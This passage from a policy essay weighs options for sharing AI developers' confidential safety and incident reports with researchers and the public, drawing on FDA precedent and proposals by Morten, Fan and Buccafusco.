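Morten proposes an option between secrecy and full disclosure, in which agencies let selected people use companies' information under strict conditions. He compares this to a garden whose keeper decides who may pick the fruit. A university researcher, for example, might study the information after promising not to share it or use it commercially, while competitors would be kept out.

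He also thinks agencies should sometimes tell the public directly. In 1941 FDA inspectors found that the Winthrop Chemical Company had contaminated a popular antibiotic, and that people had died as a result. Winthrop had pressed two different drugs into tablets on adjacent machines in the same room, and it misled both the agency and its customers about the problem. The FDA issued a press release with details of the manufacturing process. The company reformed, and the agency developed quality rules for the whole industry. A similar account of the monitoring flaw in line 7 might help other developers avoid the same mistake, though officials would have to make sure it didn't also help an attacker.

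For line 4, controlled access has an advantage over a single official reviewer because several independent experts could examine the developer's reasons, and one might notice a bad assumption that the others missed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports worked somewhat similarly, but Anthropic chose whether to invite METR. Under Morten's model, the agency would choose the researchers and write the conditions.

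The arrangement depends on the agency having something to share. California receives only a summary of line 4, so outside researchers would learn little from its files. The European AI Office would have much more to share because signatories of the Code of Practice send it unredacted reports, but Morten's legal argument concerns American federal agencies and wouldn't authorize the AI Office to share them. A leak would also be harmful, and a promise not to compete, which protects a training method reasonably well, is much less adequate for the weapon-related questions in line 3.

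Fan proposed a related system, "bounded access", for trained researchers supervised by an ethics board. She would remove company and product names from some of the data to avoid damaging brands or causing premature panic. Removing names could work for a study of monitoring failures at several developers, but it would work badly for line 1, because people need to know *which* model gives novices help with a biological weapon. Readers could also often guess the name, because there are so few frontier developers.

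### Rules for particular kinds of information

Buccafusco and colleagues conclude that no general test can separate useful secrets from harmful ones at a price governments would pay, and that the best available option is to limit secrecy for particular kinds of information. One example they give is Morten and Amy Kapczynski's proposal that the FDA publish safety and effectiveness data on approved drugs. Drug companies already have patents to reward their research, and many publicly funded scientists are able to analyse the data.

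The point about patents doesn't apply to danger findings, but developers don't need a reward for risk assessments that the law already requires. A rule modelled on the chemical and pesticide laws would make developers publish certain findings even if they were trade secrets. It would also be cheaper to enforce than a review of each claim, because an official could check whether a developer had reported that its model crossed its danger threshold without having to hear evidence about competitors.

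Such a rule would not settle disputes over methods and detailed reasons, so a reviewer or a court would still be useful. Buccafusco and colleagues also recommend "black box" testing, in which experts study a system's answers without seeing how it works. Outside laboratories can already test released models this way, but they can't use it to find the cause of an incident.

Stricter rules on redaction could also encourage developers to write less. A developer that expects to lose a dispute over line 7 could omit the cause from its report, and a reviewer who saw only the unredacted report would not notice. The reviewer would need to compare the report with a sample of the test records and incident logs behind it. Because this would cost more and expose more secrets, it should be limited to a few reports chosen at random and any that followed a serious incident.
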